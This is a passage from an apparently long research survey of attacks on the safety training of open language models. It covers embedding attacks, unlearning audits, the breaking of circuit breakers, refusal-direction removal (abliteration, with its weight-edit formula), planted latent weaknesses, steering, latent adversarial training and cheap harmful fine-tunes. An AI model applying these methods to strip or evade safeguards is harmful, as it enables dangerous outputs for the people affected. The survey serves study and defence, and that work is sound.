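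Universal attacks trained on half of the harmful requests had a cumulative success rate near 100 per cent on the other half. For the Llama models, some attacks did better after training on only a quarter of the requests. The team attributes this to the smaller number of optimisation steps, since vectors from the final step consistently did worse than earlier ones. GCG's transfer results had followed much the same pattern.

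They also compared a universal attack with fine-tuning on Llama 2. Trained on 130 requests, the attack reached a success rate of 88.8 per cent on the rest after 30 steps, while fine-tuning took 50 steps to reach the same rate. After 90 steps the attack reached 93.6 per cent. It used less memory and needed only affirmative openings, not examples of harmful answers. This makes its results easier to interpret, because the fine-tuned model could have learned from the harmful conversations it was trained on. The comparison covers only one way of fine-tuning, and Hossain and colleagues later found the embedding attack's effect mild in *TAMPERBENCH*.

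### Facts that a model should have forgotten

The same attack can test whether unlearning removed the knowledge it was supposed to remove. Schwinn and colleagues wrote 55 short-answer questions to test a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The original Llama 2 answered 34.5 per cent correctly and the unlearned model 3.6 per cent. The best attack raised the unlearned model's score to 30.9 per cent.

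That figure comes from a variant that also converts the hidden states at earlier layers into tokens, as if each were the last layer, and counts a question as answered if the right answer appears in any of the outputs. Most of the correct answers came from the last layer, and the first 16 layers contributed none. The best result with the last layer alone was 25.5 per cent.

Much of this recovery didn't require an attack on the embeddings. When the team sampled 100 random answers to each question from the unlearned model, at a setting that made unlikely words more common, the right answer turned up for 27.8 per cent of questions. Combining sampling with the attack raised this to 38.2 per cent, above the original model's 34.5 per cent. But the original model gave only one answer per question, so it may have known more than its score shows. Some of the right answers found in 100 tries may also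 be lucky guesses. Testing a model that wasn't trained on the books with the same number of tries would show how many.

TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, gives more control over what a model has seen. The team trained Llama 2 on the invented facts, then used two methods to make it forget 1 per cent of them. They scored answers by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Answers to ordinary prompts scored 0.28 and 0.26 for the two methods, and embedding attacks raised the scores to between 0.49 and 0.54. Universal attacks scored up to 0.52 on questions they were not trained on. However, a wrong answer can also score well on ROUGE-1. If the correct answer is "The author was born in Kuwait", then "The author was born in Lisbon" matches five of the six words, so some of the improvement may come from answers that are better phrased but still wrong.

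### Whether the vectors supply the answer

An attacker with unlimited control over the input might be able to make a model output anything. If so, a successful attack would not be evidence of what the model knows. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* and support it with experiments.

They optimised free vectors until the model produced a complete answer from the TOFU or Harry Potter material, and recorded how many vectors it took. If unlearning had removed the facts, the unlearned model should need more vectors than one that still has them. On Llama 2, answers about TOFU's invented authors took an average of 2.95 vectors for the model trained on them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after seven kinds of unlearning. The original Llama 2, which had never seen them, needed 3.07. None of the differences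 was statistically significant. The figures varied so much between answers that this alone would be fairly weak evidence, but they also made models produce strings of random characters, which no model could have learned. One vector was enough for 150 characters, and ten for more than 400.

This is less surprising given how much information an embedding can hold. Chen and colleagues drew from 94 characters, so each character carries $\log_2 94 \approx 6.6$ bits of information, and 150 characters carry about 980 bits. An embedding of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits. A real token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15 bits, so twenty tokens carry only about 300 bits, too few to specify every such string. A freely chosen embedding can in effect contain the answer, which the model then outputs.

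The optimised vectors can contain only the information that the optimisation puts there. Chen and colleagues optimised toward a text that includes the answer. Schwinn and colleagues instead used the target "Sure, the answer is" for every TOFU question, and for Harry Potter they checked by hand that no target gave the answer away. Their gradient therefore has no information about the fact in question, however much the vectors could hold. They used the right answer only for scoring, where they counted the best of many attempts.

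Results on held-out questions also suggest that the answers came from the model rather than the attack vectors. Schwinn and colleagues optimised one universal attack on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions, and it recovered 28.6 per cent of the answers to the others, nearly as many as the best attack recovered on its own training questions. The vectors could hardly have held answers to questions they were never fitted to. If they were supplying the answers, adding more vectors should also have helped, but with the last layer alone, the success rate of universal attacks fell from 25.5 per cent with one vector to 16.4 per cent with twenty.

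So the objection invalidates an audit that uses the answer as its target, but not one that uses a neutral target and new questions. In early trials on the Harry Potter case, Chen and colleagues noticed that ordinary prompting made the unlearned model reveal all the supposedly forgotten material when they used a chat format and rephrased the questions by hand. This confirms the embedding attack's result that the knowledge was still there and that users could reach it.

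*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) extends the worry about supplied answers to fine-tuning and text prompts, and proposes that a test should put as little new information as possible into the model. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) makes nearly the opposite criticism: benchmarks such as WMDP contain only direct questions, with no attempt to force the information out, so they can't distinguish forgetting from suppression. An attack with a neutral target and held-out questions largely meets both demands.

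### The dispute over circuit breakers

Andy Zou, the lead author of the GCG paper, also led work on a defence. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model so that its hidden states go off course when it starts to write something harmful. If $h$ is a hidden state in the original model and $h'$ the corresponding one in the model under training, the loss is

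$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(h, h')\big) + c_r\,\|h - h'\|.$$

The first term applies to harmful texts. The cosine is 1 when the two states point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so training turns the new state away from the old one. The second term keeps the hidden states of harmless texts where they were. During training, the weight $c_s$ falls and $c_r$ rises. The team reasons that a harmful answer depends on much the same internal states whichever prompt led to it, so the defence needn't anticipate particular attacks.

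The results on ordinary attacks were impressive. GCG's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 44.5 to 2.5 per cent, and the model lost almost none of its general ability. The success rate of forcing the model to begin with an affirmative opening fell from 84.9 to 3.3 per cent. Even an embedding attack's success rate fell from 80.4 to 9.6 per cent. Zou and colleagues called the embedding attack "unrealistically strong", but also presented robustness to it as evidence about the worst case.

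Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, were suspicious because unlimited attacks on continuous inputs had always succeeded in other fields. They changed the embedding attack by switching to the signed gradient, starting from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of identical letters, and collecting twenty answers per request during the search instead of one at the end.

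| Embedding attack on models with circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Signed gradient and new starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with twenty answers per request | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes improved the search and show how far the original attack had fallen short. The third also changed what counts as success, so the 100 per cent isn't directly comparable with the original 9.6 per cent. The judge's errors don't seem to explain the higher figure. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 random answers and found one wrongly marked as harmful, but other answers to the same request were harmful. They also found three harmful answers among 20 that the judge had marked as harmless.

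Zou and colleagues describe circuit breakers as removing a model's ability to produce harmful output, but the new attack shows that the ability was still there. For an open model, this is also a practical failure of the defense. For a closed model, Schwinn and Geisler agree that the attack is unrealistically strong, and they recommend it mainly as a sanity check on claims of very high robustness.

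The attack is too strong to show what prompts can do, like the one in the previous section's example that hardly any model could withstand. It also scored 100 per cent on Vicuna, on the chat version of Llama 2 and on a Mistral model without circuit breakers. The 2.5 per cent for GCG is therefore better evidence about prompts, but it may make the defence look stronger than it is, because GCG aims only for an affirmative opening and circuit breakers are designed to stop the model after one. Schwinn and Geisler mention early reports of successful hand-written jailbreaks, some of which only changed the spacing of the text.

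A less exhaustive embedding attack can help predict how vulnerable a model is to prompt attacks. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) ran six kinds of prompt attack on 33 open models, some with circuit breakers. They tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any prompt worked. This took about half an hour of computing per request, while an embedding attack took about five seconds. Across models, the success rates of the prompt and embedding attacks had a linear correlation of 0.87. The two rates also rose and fell roughly together when the team trained circuit breakers into Llama 3 for different numbers of steps. Che and colleagues likewise found a correlation between the success of embedding and prompt attacks in models trained to forget hazardous biology.

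But Beyer and colleagues ranked the models slightly better with the least demanding test, which was to ask each harmful question once with no attack. The resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the order under the full set of prompt attacks. The embedding attack was more useful for estimating how often prompt attacks would succeed, because plain requests worked less than 5 per cent of the time on all but the weakest models. It also ranked models better when testers had fewer than 50 requests, too few to measure such small rates. These results come from fairly small models and a fixed set of automatic attacks, so the correlations may not hold for larger models or determined human attackers. As models refuse more reliably, testers will need more plain requests to tell them apart, so the embedding attack should become relatively more useful.

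## Small changes to hidden states in models that pass ordinary tests

An embedding attack with no size limit breaks almost every chat model, so it can't show which ones are closest to failing. A small change to the hidden states might show this if it breaks only some models. Such tests grew out of a discovery about how chat models refuse requests.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. In each one they found a single direction in the hidden states that largely controls whether the model refuses. To find it, they ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the hidden states just after the instruction ends, where the model is about to start its reply. If $\mu$ is the average state for the harmful instructions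 and $\nu$ the average for the harmless ones, the direction is the difference of the two means:

$$r = \mu - \nu, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\|r\|}.$$

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to any one instruction, such as its topic or length. Each layer and position gives a slightly different $r$. The team tested each $r$ on separate instructions and kept the one that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, while changing little else.

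Removing the direction means subtracting from each hidden state whatever part of it lies along $\hat r$:

$$h' = h - (\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r.$$

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, averaging (4, 5) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then $r$ is (3, 4) and $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8), and the subtraction moves both averages to the same point, (0.16, −0.12). Later layers can no longer use the difference between them to start a refusal. When the team made this subtraction at every layer and position, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding $r$ made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

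An attacker can make the removal permanent by editing every matrix $W$ that writes to the hidden states:

$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\mathsf T} W.$$

The edited model can't write anything along $\hat r$, so it behaves exactly as if that component were subtracted during every run. Users of open models call this edit abliteration, a blend of "obliteration" and "ablation", which is researchers' term for removing part of a network to see what it does. Abliterated versions of many open models now circulate. Arditi and colleagues estimate that the computing costs less than five dollars for a model with 70 billion weights.

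Abliteration uses harmful instructions but no harmful answers, so it adds little or no knowledge of weapons or fraud, and the edited model's explanations draw on what it had already learned. After the edit, most scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed within the margin of error, but scores on TruthfulQA, whose questions touch on conspiracies and misinformation, consistently fell.

On Qwen 7B, the edit succeeded on 79.2 per cent of harmful requests, about the same as GCG with a separate suffix for each request. On Llama 2 7B, it succeeded on only 22.6 per cent when the conversation began with the developer's standard safety instructions, but on 79.9 per cent without them, and anyone running the model at home can leave them out.

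Che and colleagues worried that tampering attacks and prompt attacks might work through different mechanisms, but in at least one case they seem to share one. Arditi and colleagues took a GCG suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B and added it to 128 harmful instructions. The hidden states' alignment with the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless instructions, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. Attention heads that normally attend to the harmful instruction and write to the refusal direction had shifted to the suffix. The team examined only one suffix on one small model.

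Later work suggests that describing refusal as a single direction is too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each, although adding any of them has much the same effect. Removing directions also leaves some components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found cones of directions that control refusal, and work by Zhao and colleagues that separated refusal from a model's representation of harm. A model can apparently represent a request as harmful and still comply. If a model stops refusing when one direction is removed, its refusals depended on that direction, but a model that keeps refusing may have another vulnerable direction that the tester missed.

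### Three models with a planted weakness

Jiang and colleagues built models that look alike in ordinary tests but respond differently when the hidden states at one layer are changed slightly. Such a change is a smaller intervention than removing a direction at every layer.

They started from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and fine-tuned a copy of each to comply openly with harmful requests. At a middle layer, they subtracted the original's average hidden state on harmful requests from the harmful copy's, which gave them one fixed vector. They scaled it to 6 per cent of the typical length of a hidden state. Then they trained another copy of the original to minimise a loss with, in outline, three parts:

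$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pushed}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ is low if the model refuses harmful requests and otherwise behaves like the original. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pushed}}$ is low if the model complies with the same requests while the fixed vector is added to its hidden states. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$ pulls the model's ordinary hidden states in the middle layers towards those of the harmful copy. The team calls the result a dissociated model.

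On 60 harmful requests with no attack, the dissociated models complied no more often than the originals. The team also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, to tell the original models' refusals from their compliant answers. It worked almost perfectly on the dissociated models too, so it did not reveal the change.

The probe was probably an easy test to pass, however, because it read hidden states from the answer itself. A refusal and a set of harmful instructions differ in nearly every word, so almost any competent model would represent them differently. At the last token of the request, the dissociated models' hidden states lay 98 to 99 per cent of the way from the original model's to the harmful copy's, along the harmful direction at the middle layer. A probe at that position might have caught them, but the auditor would need to know which direction to check, and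 the team found it only by making a harmful copy.

### The bounded attack and its score

The main attack looks for a push $\delta$ at the middle layer that makes an affirmative opening as likely as possible:

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\log p(\text{affirmative opening}\mid h_\ell+\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon.$$

The search takes 16 gradient steps and shortens $\delta$ whenever its length exceeds the limit $\epsilon$. Jiang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to the length of the planted vector but gave the search no information about that vector's direction. For the random control, they drew vectors within the same limit.

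They also wanted to measure how much safety a model loses for a push of a given size. Their Latent Vulnerability Score for a request $x$ is

$$\text{LVS}_\ell(x) = \frac{\max\big(0,\;S(y)-S(y')\big)}{\log(1+\|\delta\|_2)+10^{-4}},$$

where $y$ is the normal answer, $y'$ is the answer under attack, and $S$ is a harmlessness rating from another model. If a push of length 3 lowers the rating by 1.5, the score is about 1.08. A push of length 15 with the same effect scores 0.54, so a push five times as long only halves the score. The logarithm keeps a few very long pushes from dominating the results. The team reports the median across 24 requests, from a separate set of attacks with a different size limit.

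| Model | Complies with no attack | Optimised push | Random push | LVS | Fine-tuning steps to 80% compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 0% | 3% | 1% | 0.22 | 10 |
| Gemma, dissociated | 0% | 54% | 0% | 0.56 | 5 |
| Llama, original | 2% | 9% | 5% | 0.23 | 16.7 |
| Llama, dissociated | 0% | 86% | 1% | 0.71 | 5 |
| Qwen, original | 13% | 48% | 12% | 0.08 | 25 |
| Qwen, dissociated | 5% | 82% | 7% | 0.22 | 5 |

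Optimised pushes succeeded on 54 to 86 per cent of requests for the dissociated models and 3 to 48 per cent for the originals, while random pushes never succeeded on more than 12 per cent. The dissociated models are therefore vulnerable to pushes in particular directions rather than fragile in general.

The random control is a limited test because a random push barely moves the state along the planted vector. Gemma's hidden states have 2,304 dimensions, and a random vector in that space is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance. Typically only about $1/\sqrt{2304} = 1/48$ of its length lies along that direction, so a random push of 6 per cent moves the state by about 0.1 per cent along the planted vector. The control rules out general fragility at this size but can't show that harmful directions are rare. Optimised pushes also made the original Qwen model, which had no planted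 weakness, fail far more often than random ones did.

The Latent Vulnerability Score has to be read alongside the table's other columns. Qwen's original model has the lowest score, yet optimised pushes broke it far more often than they broke the other two originals. The score depends on the scale of a model's hidden states, so Jiang and colleagues compare scores only between versions of the same model. In those comparisons, the dissociated models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as the originals, although for Qwen the interval around the difference includes zero. An openly harmful model scores close to zero because it has no safety left for an attack to remove. The score was also zero in the last layers of one Qwen model, even though a judge still marked a quarter of the attacked answers as harmful.

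Copying the dissociated models' middle-layer hidden states into the original models raised the originals' compliance from 0 to 17 per cent for Gemma, from 2 to 55 for Llama and from 13 to 43 for Qwen. The hidden states were therefore enough to produce some of the harm without the altered weights. Adding one fixed harmful vector, 6 per cent as long as a hidden state, at layer 13 raised dissociated Gemma's compliance from 0 to 96 per cent, but had no such effect at any other layer tested. This mostly confirms that the training worked, since the team had trained the model to comply when this vector was added.

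Harmful fine-tuning is a more independent check because it doesn't use the planted vector. All three dissociated models reached 80 per cent compliance by step 5, when the team first checked, after 20 training examples. The originals took 10 to 25 steps. These examples came from a different part of the collection the team had used to build the models. With harmful examples from an unrelated collection, the dissociated models took 5 to 13 steps and the originals 12 to 20. The lead shrank for Llama and Qwen, but all three dissociated models still reached 80 per cent sooner than their originals.

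### Whether text could reach the same weakness

Jiang and colleagues ran GCG, an attack that needs only text once its search is over, on both Llama models with the same 25 requests and settings. It succeeded on 52 per cent of requests for the dissociated model and 16 per cent for the original. Runs that produced the affirmative opening took a median of 21 steps for the dissociated model and 166 for the original.

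In this pair, the model that was more vulnerable to changes in its hidden states was also more vulnerable to adversarial text. Ordinary testing had shown a gap in the same direction when five of 15 simple hand-written jailbreaks worked on the dissociated Llama and none worked on the original. The team attributes this gap to chance, partly because the Gemma models differed slightly in the opposite direction, and 15 prompts are too few to decide. But given the GCG result, a few hundred ordinary jailbreaks might have separated the two Llamas without access to their hidden states. The claim that behavioural tests can't distinguish the models is better supported for direct requests than for jailbreaks.

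One pair of models can't establish that weakness to small changes in hidden states generally predicts weakness to text attacks. Training a model to comply when its hidden states are pushed may make compliance easier to reach by any route, and ordinary training may not link the two weaknesses. The small push's success rate also wasn't an upper limit on the success rate of text attacks. On the original Llama, GCG succeeded 16 per cent of the time and the optimised push 9 per cent. The gap could be chance, since the tests used different requests and GCG was tested on only 25, but a small push can be expected to underestimate text attacks when prompts can produce hidden states that it can't reach.

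The planted weaknesses show that such models can exist, but not that developers produce them by accident. All three models are also small, with 2 to 3 billion weights. Jiang and colleagues found little sign of the same pattern in four released models with safety training and 7 to 9 billion weights. Only Qwen2.5-7B showed a clear difference between a targeted and a random push. Steering it away from refusal made it comply with 16 of 60 requests, compared with 8 for a random vector of the same size. Even in this model, the optimised push did not clearly beat its control. They also tested Dolphin, a version of Llama 3 whose makers had removed its safeguards. It complied with 73 per cent of requests before any attack, and random pushes worked about as well as targeted ones.

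These mostly negative results are weak evidence of safety. None of the small pushes broke Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, one of the four models tested, but Schwinn and Geisler had already broken a Llama 3 8B model with circuit breakers on every request by attacking its embeddings without a size limit. The ordinary Llama 3 8B also complied with at most 8 per cent of requests under the small pushes, although it stops refusing when someone removes the refusal direction throughout the model. An attacker who downloads a model can make a push larger than 6 per cent, so surviving one of that size does not protect it.

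### How small the push is

A year earlier, *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had reported much greater fragility. Its Activation Steering Attack (ASA) adds a vector at one layer as the model generates each token. In the simplest version, the vector is random. That version succeeded on 89 of 100 harmful requests with Qwen2.5-7B, a safety-trained model, and on 96 with the similar Llama 3.1 8B.

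These figures count a request as broken if the attack worked at any layer. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so the attack had 28 attempts at each request. At the most vulnerable layer alone, the random vector succeeded on 45 per cent of requests for Qwen and 41 per cent for Llama. Those rates are still far above those of the random controls in Jiang and colleagues' survey, which never exceeded 15 per cent on models with safety training.

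The size of the push probably explains much of the difference. Gu and colleagues rescale their vector so that its numbers have the same mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ as the numbers in the hidden state. For a vector of $d$ numbers, this fixes the length:

$$\|\delta\|^2 = d\,(m^2+s^2) = \|h\|^2.$$

The push is therefore as long as the hidden state, about 17 times the length of a 6 per cent push. If the two are roughly perpendicular, adding them rotates the hidden state by about 45 degrees. A shift of that size can disrupt much more than refusal, although the team describes such shifts as small. The rescaling keeps the numbers in a normal range, and without it the output could degenerate.

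The direction of a perturbation still matters at this size. A second version of ASA takes the sign of the gradient of the loss on a harmful answer and rescales it in the same way. At the most vulnerable layer, it raised success from 45 to 74 per cent for Qwen and from 41 to 82 per cent for Llama. Gu and colleagues also combined ASA with a short GCG search, which raised success on Llama from 14 to 93 per cent. But random vectors alone had reached 96 per cent on that model, so this result isn't evidence that perturbing the hidden states made the model more vulnerable to adversarial text.

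Other studies have found smaller effects from random pushes. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) originally reported that steering in a random direction could raise harmful compliance from zero to between 2 and 27 per cent. The conference version gives 1 to 13 per cent. It also reports comparable harm from steering along harmless features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into more interpretable parts.

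This matters outside safety testing because developers use steering to adjust a model's style or personality, and testers use it to reduce a model's awareness that it is being tested. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), a vector meant to increase "self-awareness" in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model raised attack success from 4 to 42 per cent, and to 80 per cent when combined with simple jailbreaks. Some vectors made models safer instead. Subtracting the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction reduced these effects, which suggests that some steering unintentionally does the same thing as abliteration. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing that part doesn't fully restore safety, according to *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026).

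### Training against the attack

If small internal pushes expose weaknesses, a developer can train the model to withstand them. Stephen Casper, who also led the paper on black-box audits, tried this with colleagues in 2024. In latent adversarial training, as Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, define it, an attacker and the model optimise against each other:

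$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the part of the model below the attacked layer, $g_\theta$ is the part above it, and $y_i$ is a good answer to input $x_i$. For each input, the attacker finds the small change to the hidden state that makes the good answer least likely. Training then updates the model's weights to make that answer more likely despite the change.

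Casper and colleagues mainly want the method to make models robust to failures nobody has anticipated, including those set off by unknown triggers, rather than to stop people who can write to hidden states. They accept that some of the attacked states match no real input, and regard this as an advantage because it lets training cover failures whose inputs the developer can't find. Christiano argues for pseudo-inputs in much the same way.

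The results were strongest for images. Training against attacks on hidden states gave a 68 per cent larger improvement in the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness to unfamiliar attacks than training against attacks on pixels. In a text classifier, its advantage over training against embedding attacks was about 1 per cent. In some language-model runs, the training made a planted trigger work better than before.

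Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a specific aim. Instead of making the good answer less likely, the push now makes a particular bad answer $\tilde y_i$ more likely:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big).$$

The model trains to refuse anyway. The team attacked four layers at once, which usually worked better than attacking one.

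On Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate was 19.7 per cent at first, 3.9 per cent after extra refusal training, and 0.9 per cent when that training also included attacks on embeddings and hidden states. When the attacker forced the model to begin its answer by complying, the rates were 48.8, 13.5 and 6.8 per cent. The team didn't test embedding attacks alone on Llama 3, so we can't tell how much the hidden-state attacks contributed. The model's score on a standard test of general knowledge fell slightly, from 0.638 to 0.613. The team found the model relatively hard to jailbreak by hand, but still succeeded.

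The backdoor experiment comes closest to the RSA-2048 problem. Other researchers had trained five models to give harmful answers whenever a secret phrase appeared. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove this behaviour without using the phrases, knowing only roughly what the harmful answers were like. Preference training alone had little or no effect in most cases, but adding latent attacks greatly improved the safety rating in all five models. In one model, preference training alone raised the average rating with the phrase present from −12.9 to −8.7, and adding latent attacks raised it to 2.7. In line with the theory, changes to hidden states could evidently substitute for an input that the testers did not have, at least when they knew roughly what behaviour to look for.

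The training was less effective at making forgotten knowledge hard to recover. Sheshadri and colleagues took models that had unlearned hazardous biology and computer-attack material, then trained them repeatedly on two examples of it. This retraining recovered 74.7 per cent of the score lost to ordinary unlearning, and 59.9 per cent of the score lost to unlearning with latent attacks. All of their models had fewer than 10 billion weights.

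Gu and colleagues tried a defence that needs less compute, training models to withstand random changes to hidden states at their most vulnerable layers. It reduced ASA's success rate at the most vulnerable layer from 36 to 13 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 35 to 30 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. These tests used the same kind of change as the training.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), Abbas, Petrova and colleagues tested whether latent adversarial training protects a model against removal of its refusal direction. They compared the ordinary Llama 2 7B chat model with versions they had trained against untargeted perturbations of either the embeddings or the hidden states at layer 4. They then removed each model's own refusal direction and tried 520 harmful requests. The ordinary model still refused 20.4 per cent, the one trained on hidden-state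 attacks 16.9 per cent, and the one trained on embedding attacks 38.1 per cent. The difference between the first two is within the margin of error, so training against hidden-state attacks gave no measurable protection here.

The training concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal across more. In the model trained on hidden-state attacks, two directions accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation in how hidden states differed between harmful and harmless instructions, compared with roughly 54 per cent in the ordinary model. The refusal vector taken from the trained model was also the most effective against all three models. The trained model resisted vectors taken from the others somewhat better, but anyone who can edit its hidden states can also compute its own refusal direction from a hundred pairs of instructions.

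## Short harmful fine-tunes against refusal training

Abliteration removes refusals with a calculation, but researchers already knew that a little extra training could also remove them. Three teams published this result in October 2023. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, fine-tuned models from five organisations on 100 harmful examples, using one hour on one graphics card. The models then gave harmful answers but still handled ordinary questions well. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, spent less than $200 fine-tuning several models. The largest, with 70 billion weights, then refused only about 1 per cent of harmful instructions.

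Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets also weakened safeguards, though less. Their tests included GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune.

The cost soon fell. *Badllama 3* (2024) describes removing the safety training from Llama 3 8B in five minutes for under 50 cents, and from the 70B version in 45 minutes for under $2.50. Newer methods cut these times to one minute and 30 minutes, respectively. The attacker can then share a file of less than 100 megabytes that removes the safeguards from any other copy of the model.

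A hundred examples can teach a model little about weapons or fraud, so these fine-tunes mostly gave access to knowledge the models already had. But the examples may have taught the models to comply, so the results don't show that some prompt would have made the original models comply.

### The first few tokens of an answer

These attackers undo safety training with far less work than developers put into it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) suggest an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and has little effect on the rest.

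Given 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the pretrained Llama 2, which has no safety training, to open its answers with the most effective refusal phrase cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent. For a pretrained Gemma model, the share fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. People who open with a refusal in ordinary writing seldom go on to help, and the models learned this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect just by making a refusal phrase likely.

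To see whether real chat models rely on this shortcut, the team compared them with their pretrained versions one token at a time. They used the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities $P$ is from another set $Q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

Suppose the first token can only be a refusal or an agreement, and that the chat model refuses 95 per cent of the time and the pretrained model 5 per cent. The divergence between the two models at that token is then about 2.65. If both models would continue the same way after an agreement, the divergence at the next token is zero. On harmful answers prepared in advance, the team found much higher divergence at the first few tokens than at later ones.

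They trace this to how developers train refusals. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a page of harmful instructions. When training scores the model's own answers instead, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so training rarely penalises what would follow. In the extreme case,

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{first token})\times P(\text{rest}\mid\text{first token}) = 0\times 1 = 0.$$

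Such a model never gives the harmful answer unaided, but it completes the answer for anyone who supplies the first token. The real Llama 2 chat model was less fragile. Supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer succeeded on 42.1 per cent of requests, and supplying forty succeeded on 57.0 per cent.

Fine-tuning also changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens. When the team trained the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, the loss was highest at those tokens, so the gradients were largest there. The attack success rate rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two steps, 76.4 after four and 87.9 after six.

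If changes to the first tokens cause the failure, preventing those changes should stop it. The team tested this with a training loss that multiplies the usual gradient at token $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\big(\beta_t\,[\log\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)$ is the probability that the original chat model gave to the training token, and $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ is its current probability. The two are equal when training starts, so $w_t=1$. At the second to fifth tokens, where $\beta_t$ is 2, a token that has become ten times as likely has a weight of only 0.02, so learning almost stops. At later tokens, where $\beta_t$ is 0.1, the same increase leaves the weight at 0.89. With this weighting, attacks that trained Llama 2 on harmful examples succeeded on only 4.6 per cent of requests, compared with 88.9 per cent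 under the ordinary loss. For Gemma, the rate fell from 81.6 to 1.9 per cent. The models could still learn harmless tasks about as well as before.

A fine-tuning service could adopt this loss, but someone with a copy of the weights would use the ordinary one. So the team also tried to make the model itself more robust by training Llama 2 to stop partway through a harmful answer and refuse. Supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer now worked only 2.8 per cent of the time, and GCG's success rate on one set of requests fell from 65.6 to 19.0 per cent. Harmful fine-tuning still broke the model, although in several cases it succeeded less often than before. In this model at least, resistance to fine-tuning did not improve nearly as much as resistance to text attacks, so failure under a harmful fine-tune may be weak evidence of how well a model resists prompt attacks.

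*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's hidden states still carry a signal of harm deep into an answer, but that this signal is clear only after inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of a reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a different training order made models suppress harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly, averaged across three models. Safety training can therefore affect more than the first few tokens, but this added depth hasn't yet made it hard to remove.

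### Nine attacks on 21 models

The early studies used different models, training data and scoring methods, so their results were hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues built their benchmark to test many models in the same way. They chose 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist attacks.

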